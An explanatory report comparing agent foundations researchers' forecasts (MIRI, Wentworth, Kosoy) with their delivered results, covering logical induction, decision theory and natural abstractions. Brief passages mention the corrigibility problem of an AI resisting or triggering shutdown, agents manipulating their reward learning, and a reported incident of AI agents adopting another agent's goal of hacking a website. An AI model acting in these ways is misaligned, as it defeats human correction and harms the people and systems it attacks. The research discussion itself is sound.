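# What agent foundations researchers forecast for their own programmes, and what they delivered

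## What agent foundations research is, and how its forecasts can be checked

Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical theory of agents (how they model the world, hold goals and make decisions) as a basis for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first organisations to work on the risk of human extinction from AI. MIRI introduced a technical agenda of open problems in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In 2016 it retitled the agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a second, parallel agenda it was starting. Other researchers have since used the name for work with quite different mathematics.

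The field mostly produces definitions and theorems. Several of its researchers have also published forecasts of how long their research would take, so readers can compare those forecasts with what they delivered.

### What the researchers want to understand

The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards food. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2021) asks whether that makes it an agent, whether it has a model of the world, and whether it has a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) or some other kind of goal. Suppose someone adds a chemical to the water that sets off the bacterium's food sensors but doesn't feed it, and the bacterium swims towards the chemical. Its goal may be food, and it may falsely believe it has found some. Its goal may instead be the sensor signal, in which case it has succeeded. Or it may have no goals or beliefs, only a reflex that usually leads to food in ordinary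 water. Watching it swim does not show which interpretation is right, and there is no agreed definition that would settle the question. The same interpretations are possible when an AI system does something its makers did not intend. The choice between them matters there because each implies different behaviour once the system is more capable or its surroundings change.

In *Math for AI Safety*, which invites mathematicians to work on such questions, Levine (2026) asks what increases from a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, to a chess engine, which pursues checkmate, to a human being, who chooses goals and pursues them for decades. The length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that AI systems complete about half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and stood at about sixteen hours in May 2026, but this figure measures behaviour and doesn't explain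 what a goal or a belief is. Levine also offers a simple test, which is whether a system still succeeds after it is rewired. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater fails, because it calls for more cooling as the room gets colder. Anything that kept succeeding after such rewirings would need some model of what causes what.

Economics and one school of neuroscience have competing mathematical definitions of a goal. In economics, an agent has a utility function *u* and chooses the policy with the highest expected *u*. In the neuroscience version, an agent has a distribution *g* over the observations it would like to receive, and acts so that what it observes is unsurprising under *g*. For example, an animal that "predicts" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and seeks warmth. If the utility of a history is the sum of log *g* over its observations, then minimising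 expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. The neuroscientists' formula differs from this only by an extra term that rewards the agent for gaining information.

Vanessa Kosoy, who runs one of the main programmes in the field, informally defined an agent in an interview with Will Petillo as something that has particular goals, learns sophisticated models of the world in which it is embedded, and uses them to make long-term plans. Her whole programme is an attempt to turn that definition into mathematics, and every part of it is hard to formalise. The Alignment Forum's page on *agent foundations* illustrates the difficulty with goals through the case of an AI told to maximise the number of diamond atoms, with "atom" defined in terms of classical physics. When the AI discovers quantum mechanics, nothing in its new model of the world matches the old definition, and it may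 be left without a goal. Solving this requires an account of how a goal can refer to a thing in the world when the agent's theory of that thing keeps changing.

The deepest problems arise because an agent is embedded in the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two characters to show why. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Standard theories of rational choice describe him well. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself or break. Her own decision is also one of the facts she has to reason about. Every real agent is in Emmy's position. *Embedded Agency* sorts her difficulties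 into four connected problems: how to choose, how to model a world larger than oneself, how to build a more intelligent successor that can be trusted, and how to keep one's own parts from working against each other.

In their example of the first of these, ordinary reasoning leads an agent to take a five-dollar bill when it could have taken a ten. The agent knows its own program and searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five. One such sentence is "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the five, which would make the sentence true. The first half would be true because the agent would get 5, and the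 second because logic counts any conditional with a false "if" part as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, it can then prove the sentence itself, so it takes the five. An agent that uses probabilities also fails. If it is certain that it will not do *A*, then *P*(*A*) = 0, and the probability of any result *B* given *A* is 0/0, which is undefined.

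### Why theory should come first

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the basic concepts are wrong, that people who build powerful AI while still relying on them will be in a bad position, and that the race for more capable systems is unlikely to fix them. They say they are not linking each puzzle to a particular accident, and no one expects a robot to lose five dollars this way.

MIRI calls the remedy "deconfusion", which is work meant to find the right concepts and questions for a problem before anyone tries to solve it by engineering. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, explains it with infinity. As a child he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty he no longer was. He wasn't a better mathematician than they had been,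 but others had since worked out coherent concepts that he could simply learn. Once someone has resolved a confusion in this way, others can easily learn the result.

Wentworth and Kosoy give different reasons not to rely on building systems and correcting their faults. Wentworth argues that iteration helps only people who can tell whether the last step brought them closer to their goal, and that no amount of work on a glider's range leads to the moon. Kosoy told Petillo that a trend in experimental data can break without warning when systems change in kind, and that only a theory of why the trend holds could show where it stops. She also argues that trial and error, which requires people to survive their mistakes, is adequate for today's faults but not once a single failure is a global catastrophe.

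One objection to agent foundations research is that without experiments, researchers have no way of finding out that they are wrong. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair (2025) agrees that he works without experiments and defends the approach. He reads mathematics, thinks and tries to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed an experiment. He wrote that the powerful agents he wants to understand did not exist, and that existing models did not display the phenomenon. He cites Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation without experiments, as a precedent. One commenter on the essay objects that theories of agents can be tested on human beings and current AI models, and that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a tidy formal core. Another answers that information theory and much of Einstein's physics also began in thought.

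The critic has the stronger argument on the narrow point. Thought may well produce the right definition, but people know that Turing's was right because real computers bear it out. Altair's remark about existing models is also out of date. Levine recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and that the goal came from another AI agent, not a human. None of this refutes the case for theory, but it does mean that progress needs some outside check, and that a researcher's sense of being less confused is weak evidence of it.

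### The programmes, and four ways to make a forecast

Five programmes have left enough of a record to examine. MIRI's is the oldest. Wentworth's is about natural abstractions, the idea that many different minds come to use roughly the same concepts. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda builds on the mathematics of machine learning. The other two are closer to practice and study trained neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for formal explanations of what networks do, and developmental interpretability studies how structure forms in them during training.

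Agent foundations researchers make several kinds of statements about the future, some easier to check than others. The plainest kind promises a deliverable by a date. In 2021, Wentworth wrote that he expected or hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. If there were no such algorithms by then, the forecast failed. The only remaining questions are whether something that did appear was what he promised, and how firm a forecast "expected or hoped" is.

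Wentworth estimated that the field would have a general roadmap and a set of tools in about five years. We can't tell whether an estimate like this has failed until the period ends. Before then, we can only check whether intermediate results are arriving. The estimate needs a fixed starting date, or the forecaster could repeat "five years" every year. It also needs an endpoint that other people would recognise. Wentworth's forecast is harder to check on this point because he expected to have a workable paradigm whether or not anyone else adopted it.

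Probabilities of success are harder to prove wrong. Wentworth gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time, and a single failure would be compatible with that. Testing such an estimate properly requires many forecasts by the same person, to see whether events he called 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. But no one has many alignment plans, and if this one failed in the way he feared, no one would survive to record the result. The failure of steps the estimate depends on can still count against it, especially if he doesn't then revise it.

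Forecasts made in words are hard to check because almost no outcome would contradict them. In 2018, for example, Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI would resolve enough confusion before the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with human-level ability in every domain). Phrases like this, or "good progress", can be checked only if someone fixes in advance what they mean, and MIRI partly did so. Each year from 2015 it predicted its progress in each research area on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and afterwards graded itself. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the numbers for five areas over three years. The forecast and the grade match exactly in eight of the fifteen cases. The average grade (2.7) is a little higher than the average forecast (2.4), so by its own grading MIRI did slightly better than it predicted.

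But the people who made the predictions also did the research and graded it, and the grades covered work that outsiders had not yet seen. The choice of categories also affects how accurate the forecasts look. For 2016, MIRI had predicted a 1 for Vingean reflection (how to trust a reasoner more intelligent than oneself) and gave itself a 4. It had predicted a 3 for both error tolerance and value specification, and gave itself a 1 and a 2. When it later merged most of this work under one heading, the three misses became one, a predicted 3 against a graded 4. To its credit, MIRI pointed this out itself, as readers would not have guessed it from the merged figures alone.

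### Five steps of delivery

Grades of that kind cannot be compared between programmes. The following scale can, since each step leaves something that an outsider can inspect.

1. **Definition**: a precise concept in place of an intuition.
2. **Theorem**: a proof that whatever meets the definition has some property worth knowing about.
3. **Efficient algorithm**: a procedure that finds or computes the thing at a cost someone could actually pay.
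4. **Demonstration on a trained model**: the procedure works on a neural network that nobody designed to suit the theory.
5. **Use by others**: people outside the programme make an AI system safer with it.

A theorem of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine explains, reaches the second step and goes part of the way to the third. It makes the lesson of the thermostat exact. The theorem concerns an agent that is scored by a known utility function and whose surroundings are changed in many small ways, with the agent told of each change. If the agent always does nearly as well as the best possible policy, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the part of the world that affects its score. The proof gives a procedure for doing this, which is to vary the odds of some hidden cause, note where the agent switches from one action to another, and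 solve for what it must be assuming. But the procedure needs unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy, and the theorem covers only decisions that leave the relevant parts of the environment unchanged. Levine lists as an open question how many queries would be enough if each returned just one sampled action.

Some researchers would call the scale unfair. Soares wrote that people who build machine-learning systems do not use MIRI's theories and are not supposed to, since the point of the theories is deconfusion. This is a reasonable defence of any one result, since a definition may change how engineers think without leading to an algorithm. It is a weaker defence of a whole programme, because Soares also wrote that the understanding must reach those who will need it before they build AGI, which is the fifth step. It is sensible to judge each forecast by the step it specified, and to assess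 separately how far the programme has come.

Most of the difficulty lies between the second step and the fourth, in the theory-practice gap between a theorem and a method that works on real systems such as trained neural networks. Wentworth expected most of the work of understanding to go into closing this gap. He counted that work as part of the theory, because if the theory does not work in practice, "we're still confused". He also expected the gap to be very hard to close only the first few times, just as the first field-effect transistor made later solid-state devices much easier. Kosoy told Petillo that the gap could be closed in three ways. Someone may find a theory of deep learning that connects to her theory of agents; the theory may yield new kinds of AI that people understand from the start; or engineers may copy the structure of an algorithm with proven guarantees, as they did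 when they modelled deep Q-learning on the simpler Q-learning. Each depends on work that had not been done when she spoke. With the third, the guarantees would not carry over, and engineers would have only an argument by analogy.

To estimate how long a research project will take, a forecaster can take the inside view and reason from details of the project, such as which lemma is missing and how fast the last one came, or take the outside view and look at how similar projects turned out. Wentworth took the inside view, basing his five-year estimate on the current rate of progress and a gut feeling about how close the right concepts were. He expected to need less than twelve months to put together an emergency solution but said 18 to 24 months, partly to allow for the planning fallacy, the tendency of people to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

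A weakness of the outside view is that someone must decide which fields count as similar. The prospects for agent foundations look good if it is compared with the theory of computation, but dismal if it is compared with pure mathematics as a whole. The critic who commented on Altair's essay said that nearly all pure mathematics never finds a practical use. His opponent replied that base rates leave out how much the rare successes are worth. That is a good reason to fund research that is unlikely to succeed, but not to expect it to deliver on time.

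Most of the evidence comes from the researchers themselves, in blog posts, yearly reviews and interviews, and few outsiders have graded any of it. Outsiders could hardly have graded some of MIRI's work, because in 2018 it decided to keep most new results private by default, as Soares announced. Some forecasts are also easier to check than others. Wentworth gave a date, a duration and a probability in a single essay, and anyone can now check them, but a claim that the work is going well includes no deadline to check. Ranking researchers by how many deadlines they missed would therefore favour those who never set any.

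## MIRI: from the 2014 technical agenda to the 2024 change of strategy

MIRI set almost no deadlines for its research. Between 2014 and 2024 it published an agenda, followed by many strategy posts and yearly reviews. In these it gave figures for its budget and hiring, but it described expected research progress only in words, apart from the grades it gave itself. MIRI did state in the posts what it set out to do, and it later judged its own work bluntly.

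MIRI's main focus from 2013 was agent foundations research, part of which it published. In 2017 it began a separate set of engineering-heavy research directions, which it kept private. When MIRI announced in 2020 that a project had largely failed, it meant the research begun in 2017, not agent foundations.

### The 2014 agenda

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divided six topics into fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one. Three of the topics (world models, decisions and trust in a more intelligent successor) reappeared in *Embedded Agency*. The other three were how an agent should reason about logical facts it has not had time to work out, how to make it accept correction, and how it could learn what people value.

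Soares and Fallenstein took their model of a good answer from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but it would be hard to design or trust a practical chess program without knowing what it approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence, so by their own standard an ideal solution that nobody could run would count as a success.

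In the 2014 technical agenda, MIRI's researchers gave no schedule and did not say how much of their list of problems they expected anyone to finish. They wrote that the work would help whether AI more intelligent than people arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years". They imagined how dismaying it would be if people urgently needed a theory of correctable AI in a few decades and the field had made no further progress. They chose problems they thought researchers could make progress on immediately, and conceded that the work might prove irrelevant.

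### Logical induction

The clearest success from the list came two years later, when *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gave an account of uncertainty about logical facts. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such uncertainty, because it requires *B* to be at least as probable as *A* whenever *A* implies *B*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. A real reasoner has to calculate the digit first, and needs sensible probabilities until it has done so.

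Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence *φ* of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if *φ* is true and nothing if false. On day *n* the reasoner sets a price *Pₙ*(*φ*) between 0 and 1, at which anyone may buy or sell. A slow deductive process outputs more theorems each day.

A trader is a program that takes time polynomial in *n* to produce its strategy for buying and selling on day *n*. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, considering every assignment of true and false consistent with the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

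Many good properties follow from this condition, because a trader could profit if any of them were missing. Suppose the price of *φ* kept falling below *p* − *ε* and rising above *p* + *ε* forever. A trader could buy a share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high. It would make at least 2*ε* each time without holding more than one share, thereby exploiting the market. The price must therefore settle. If the price of a theorem stayed below 1 − *ε* after its proof had appeared, a trader could buy a share every day at a sure profit. Similar arguments show that a logical inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" for large *n*, provided no efficient method predicts the digits. It also learns many patterns among true sentences long before anyone could check the sentences one by one.

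To prove that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that computes them. It lists all the permitted traders and combines them into one trading firm. A budgeting routine scales down each trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than *b* dollars. The firm includes the *k*th trader from day *k* onwards, once for every whole-dollar budget *b*, with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights limit the firm's total loss to $2, and if any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

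A second routine, the market maker, then takes the firm's strategy for the day and searches for prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. The proof that such prices exist uses an adjustment that raises each price where the firm would buy and lowers it where the firm would sell. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot profit whatever turns out to be true. The market maker approximates these prices closely enough to limit the firm's gain on day *n* to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so its total gain over all time is at most $1. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, and so no trader does.

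All of this holds in the long run, and nobody can compute in general how long the run must be. Suppose there were a computable function *f*(*φ*, *ε*) that gave, for every provable sentence *φ*, a day after which its price stays above 1 − *ε*. Then anyone could find out whether a sentence is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of *φ* and one for a day later than *f*(*φ*, *ε*), for some *ε*, on which the price is still 1 − *ε* or less. If *φ* is provable, the search for a proof succeeds. If it isn't, the price settles somewhere below 1, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence without a proof, and the search for a low price succeeds. This procedure would decide whether any sentence is provable, which is impossible in a theory that can describe computer programs. So no such function exists. (A computable bound for some narrower class of sentences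 remains possible.)

The algorithm has no definite running time either, because that depends on the order in which it lists the traders and tries out prices, and it finds the prices by brute force. "Logical Induction" calls it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The paper lists seventeen properties that good reasoning about logic might have. The algorithm has twelve of them, though it was designed for only two. It is inefficient and has no way of deciding what is worth thinking about.

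Logical induction completes the second step on the scale of delivery, with a definition and a large set of theorems, but does not reach the third. Shannon did roughly the same for chess, although his tree could guide people who built chess programs, and logical induction has had no comparable use. In 2018 Soares called it an interesting hint about how real reasoners handle mathematical uncertainty and said it was not a full answer.

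### The rest of the list

An agent that builds a more intelligent successor cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, since it would then have to be just as intelligent itself. It needs a general argument, such as "my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound". In formal logic this argument leads to trouble, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of any strength cannot prove its own consistency. In 2014 there were only partial solutions in toy models. Logical induction supplied a version for probabilities. Very roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give *φ* a probability above *p*, it already gives *φ* a probability of at least about *p*:

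*E*(*φ* now, given that *P*(*φ*) later > *p*) ≳ *p*

The rule needs an exception for paradoxes. One example is the sentence "my future probability for this sentence will be below one half". If the future probability is one half or more, the sentence is false, and the present reasoner should be able to see that. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp threshold *p* with a gradual one, which leaves the reasoner free to disagree with its future self about such sentences. The theorem is a second-step result, but it covers only a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs, which is not enough for an agent that has goals to preserve and builds a successor of a new design.

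Soares said in 2018 that he had solved the original version of a harder problem, "tiling agents", which is to model agents that can build and trust further agents like themselves. He wrote that the paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In its fundraising post that year, MIRI described its other recent agent foundations results as relatively small by comparison. MIRI did not list the paper among its public work at the end of 2020. Outsiders cannot inspect an unpublished solution, so this report does not place it on the scale.

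In decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein had one striking result from the start. Two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, each able to read the other's source code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem implies that two such programs do cooperate, and a program that always defects cannot take advantage of them. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced Andrew Critch's later proof of a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, together with a matching result about cooperation. The central problem was to say what would follow if a deterministic program did something that it does not do. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, all on Soares's list of MIRI's achievements, describe how an agent should choose once that question has an answer, but none of them supplies an agreed definition of the answer. Decision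 theory therefore has theorems about special cases, but has not fully completed the first step towards solving its main problem.

In his informal notes, *November 2019 Research Thoughts*, Abram Demski (2019) wrote that he had spent more than two years on decision theory, much of it trying to make updateless decision theory work with logical induction. Around December 2018 he gave up that aim and turned to learning theory, the mathematics of how well a learner can do. By November 2019 he and Caspar Oesterheld were studying decision markets, in which experts bet on the results of possible actions and the prices guide the choice. This work had "not yet produced significant results". For the coming year he hoped for some basic results on these markets and, at best, results on bargaining and coordination.

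A year later Demski chose four pieces for MIRI's review of 2020, and none of them was about decision markets or bargaining, where he had hoped for results. One was a revised argument that an agent following causal decision theory can be made to lose money through a series of bets, which he described as "a large-ish decision theory result". Another was an agenda for learning norms, which is closer to the work on richer human feedback that he had also expected to do. His forecast was much more specific than anything MIRI's leaders published about the research.

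MIRI formalised a toy problem in corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it). The problem is how to give an agent preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop people from pressing it. Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" method solved part of this. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the problem and was one of the supporting papers for Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. In 2018 Soares still listed an early statement of the problem, and no solution, among MIRI's achievements. This work did not complete even the first step, because there was no general definition of corrigibility.

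Value learning began from a similar position. A system trained on examples of happy people labelled "good" might conclude that people value lifelike dolls with happy faces, because nothing in the examples rules that out. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a method that would let a system notice such gaps and ask. MIRI's second agenda (Taylor and colleagues, 2016), which described eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems, covered both value learning and tolerance of human error. MIRI gave both topics low grades that year, which suggests that little came of the work at first. One later result did reach the second step. In 2020 Armstrong, a MIRI research associate based at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked with three DeepMind researchers on agents that learn their reward function while they act. They showed how such an agent can manipulate the learning process, and stated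 the conditions under which it cannot.

The remaining topic is world models, the subject of MIRI's favourite public work of 2020. MIRI singled out infra-Bayesianism, from Kosoy's programme, which MIRI helped to fund, and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, with set channels for input and output. In a Cartesian frame, that boundary depends on how one chooses to divide the situation into agent and environment. This is a new definition, which Garrabrant left for others to develop further. No published result on any of the six topics reaches the third step.

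### The private research of 2017 to 2020

MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing the agent foundations agenda. Soares described the new directions a year later without technical details. The largest aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. MIRI's staff were building software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, and they warned that their algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon.

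Soares made several forecasts about this work, none of them numerical. He wrote that no one at MIRI expected the research "to die soon", and that some hoped it would make it possible to tackle every basic alignment problem. Good engineers from many backgrounds could now speed it up, he said, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician. He also expected the new policy of secrecy to make the research significantly faster on net, even though MIRI would lose feedback, collaborators and funding.

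MIRI had aimed to hire about ten new researchers in two years, and MIRI (2019) reported eight hires, with a ninth due in February. MIRI was still excited about its research directions and felt it was making steady progress, but said it was disappointed with the concrete results so far.

A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was referring to the private research on foundations that did not rely on gradient descent. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left before AGI. About three years had passed since the research was announced, and about two since the post in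 which nobody expected it to end soon.

The same review listed MIRI's public agent foundations work separately and praised it. The failure may still be evidence about agent foundations, because Soares had earlier called the new research "quite contiguous" with it and had predicted that people unexcited by logical induction would be unexcited by the new research too. Outsiders cannot judge how strong this evidence is, because MIRI never published the technical details. Nobody can properly test the forecast about secrecy either, although slow progress under the policy does not support it.

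MIRI's spending was easier to predict. It had forecast $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020 and spent slightly more than the upper figure, mainly because of the pandemic. Its largest supporter that year was the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave $4.38 million. The grant is a favourable outside judgement of a kind, but most of MIRI's research was private, so the size of the grant is weak evidence of the quality of the results.

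### The change of strategy

After 2020 MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size and did not try to expand it. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that the field had made little progress on alignment relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would now prioritise policy and public communication over research. Unlike its 2020 judgement, this one applied to agent foundations, along with nearly everyone else's work.

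The update also includes a rare numerical forecast, from an autumn 2023 poll in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive. The median estimate was nine years away, and the mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52. The 2014 agenda had left the arrival date open, at anywhere between ten and a hundred years away. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, recorded her disagreement with the new priorities. She argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term, and that MIRI should use its agent foundations experience to support regulation.

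MIRI said in that update that it would continue its alignment research programmes in the coming year and expand its research team. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that it was still supporting various technical research programmes. The agent foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. It had considered and rejected both giving the team a new focus and hosting it as an independent group with its own funding. It praised the team's "stellar work". Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team.

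One reader of the announcement asked why MIRI, which wanted to halt AI development, would drop research that could use the extra time. Someone at MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team he concluded that the team would do better in its own institution than in one that had lost hope in its work. By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

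Three of the former members, Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, have since joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni on a new team at Resolution, an organisation that works on automating alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists three current projects: one on concepts, which builds on a theory called Condensation, one on trust and legitimacy, and one on better foundations for game theory. He sets no dates. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. The researchers and the leaders who stopped funding them therefore agree that time may run out, but disagree about whether the work is worth continuing.

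### Why progress was slow

In 2020 and 2024, MIRI judged the speed of its work against a deadline that had moved closer. An organisation that produces one result like logical induction every few years may be doing well if it has a century, but badly if it has nine years. The 2014 agenda set no date, so MIRI could hardly have been late by that standard. But a shorter deadline cannot explain why so much of the agenda was still at the first step after ten years.

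In *The Plan*, Wentworth explained why he expected to make faster progress than MIRI had. He thought MIRI had asked how to build an AI with chosen properties, such as stable goals, when it should have asked how agents work in general. MIRI started with programs that prove theorems about their own actions, and he argued that no one trying to understand a bacterium's decisions would start there. He made the same complaint about tiling agents. He saw a theory of agents that copy themselves as a first model of evolution, which researchers could check against real organisms if they added small copying errors. He thought MIRI's version, in which one proof system proves things about the next, suited an AI that modifies itself and little else. He expected the general theory to be easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning all supply data for it.

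He said the criticism fitted some people at MIRI much better than others, and he thought the team had begun to ask more general questions since *Embedded Agency*. He also called MIRI the best organisation at this kind of work, and gave that as his reason for criticising it in particular.

The agenda supports Wentworth's account of what MIRI was trying to do, and partly answers him, though it was written seven years earlier. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately limited themselves to tools for building aligned systems, rather than intelligent systems in general, because they feared that people might learn how to build something very powerful before they knew how to align it. The narrower question was therefore partly a safety measure, and may have been worth some loss of speed. Logical induction, MIRI's best result, also fits Wentworth's account badly, since its criterion applies to any reasoner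 with limited time for deduction. His point about data is stronger, because MIRI's theorists had few ways to learn from the world that they were on the wrong track, and Demski needed more than a year to abandon one approach by thought alone. Whether the general question is also quicker to answer depends on how Wentworth's own programme has gone.

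## Natural abstractions: Wentworth's yearly forecasts and what became of them

Every December from 2021 to 2025, Wentworth published a research plan or an update to it. Most of these posts give a time estimate, a probability or a promised piece of work, and the later ones report how the research has gone. MIRI's leaders published nothing as easy to check. Wentworth admits his failures plainly, although he alone decides how serious each one is.

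*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) uses Wentworth's usual example, a gas in a box, to explain why different minds might share the same concepts (the natural abstraction hypothesis). Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion, so an observer who starts with even a little uncertainty soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same, and they carry all the information that still helps to predict the gas. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to summarise the gas in these terms, because these facts about the gas don't depend on the observer. If trees, people and goals are also natural abstractions, a trained neural network should contain something that corresponds to each of them, and a general method might find it.

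### 2021: a thermometer for abstractions

*The Plan* had two serious steps: sorting out researchers' confusions about agency, then building an AI that learns human values correctly and acts on them. Wentworth gave it better than even odds, but those odds depended heavily on his forecast that the whole field would have a paradigm, with a general roadmap and a toolset, within about five years.

Wentworth considered it reasonably likely that work on abstraction would bring this about. If researchers could efficiently extract all the natural abstractions from a simulated environment or a trained network, they could measure whether the network contains a concept of a tree or of human values. He compared this to the arrival of the thermometer in the study of heat, and called the device a "thermometer of abstraction".

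Wentworth had already spent a couple of years on abstraction and was trying to turn the theory into algorithms that he hoped to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. He planned for engineers to then apply them to interpretability, the study of what a trained network represents and computes internally, while he moved on to selection theorems. These would describe what kinds of structure training and evolution tend to produce, and the first theorem would explain why neural networks and living things so often consist of fairly separate parts. He expected such theorems to take him most of the way to his goal. His forecast about the algorithms therefore implied that the hard conceptual work on abstraction was nearly over.

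### 2022: on pace, without the algorithms

A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth wrote that the plan was going "Pretty well!" He said he had privately expected it to take about eight years, with about three for the core concepts of agent foundations and five for crossing the theory-practice gap, with some overlap. This was his inside view, extrapolated from how fast the work felt. The better than even odds he had given earlier were his outside view, which allowed for the planning fallacy and bad surprises. His gut feeling now was that the first year had gone about as fast as he had privately estimated, or slightly faster, which left seven years. He had also become a little more optimistic.

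Nobody else could check this verdict, because readers learned of the eight-year timeline only after its first year had passed, and Wentworth had not listed what should exist by then. He did not deliver the one result he had forecast for 2022, efficient algorithms to compute natural abstractions in simulated environments. He wrote that he had been hoping for these but that this "basically didn't happen". A year earlier he had written "expect/hope", not just "hope", and had wanted algorithms that engineers could then apply to trained networks.

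He described two experiments. One used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. Some patterns hold together and travel across the grid, so people readily see them as objects, although no cell moves. A method for extracting abstractions should find these objects from the cells alone. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade both tried and failed to calculate the natural abstractions in this world.

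The other experiment went better. Wentworth calculated what he called "local" natural abstractions in a small image-generating network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He reported that this worked "quite well". He had written up neither experiment, so readers had only his brief descriptions.

He gave several reasons for the missing algorithms. In the first half of 2022 he had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop, which he regretted. He had also spent time writing introductory arguments and training new researchers, mostly through the MATS programme. He thought the training was worthwhile because he estimated that his version of the programme saved each participant at least three years of working through the same bad ideas.

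Lack of time cannot fully explain the missing algorithms, because Wentworth did not yet have the mathematics for them. In the same post he wrote that running an experiment and studying the results takes a few days, or a couple of weeks at most, and that theory was again what held him up. Yet he also judged that theory had gone considerably faster than he expected, and practice only mildly slower. He recognized that when theory runs ahead of schedule and practice falls behind, the theory may be losing touch with reality, but he thought the difference was still too small to worry about.

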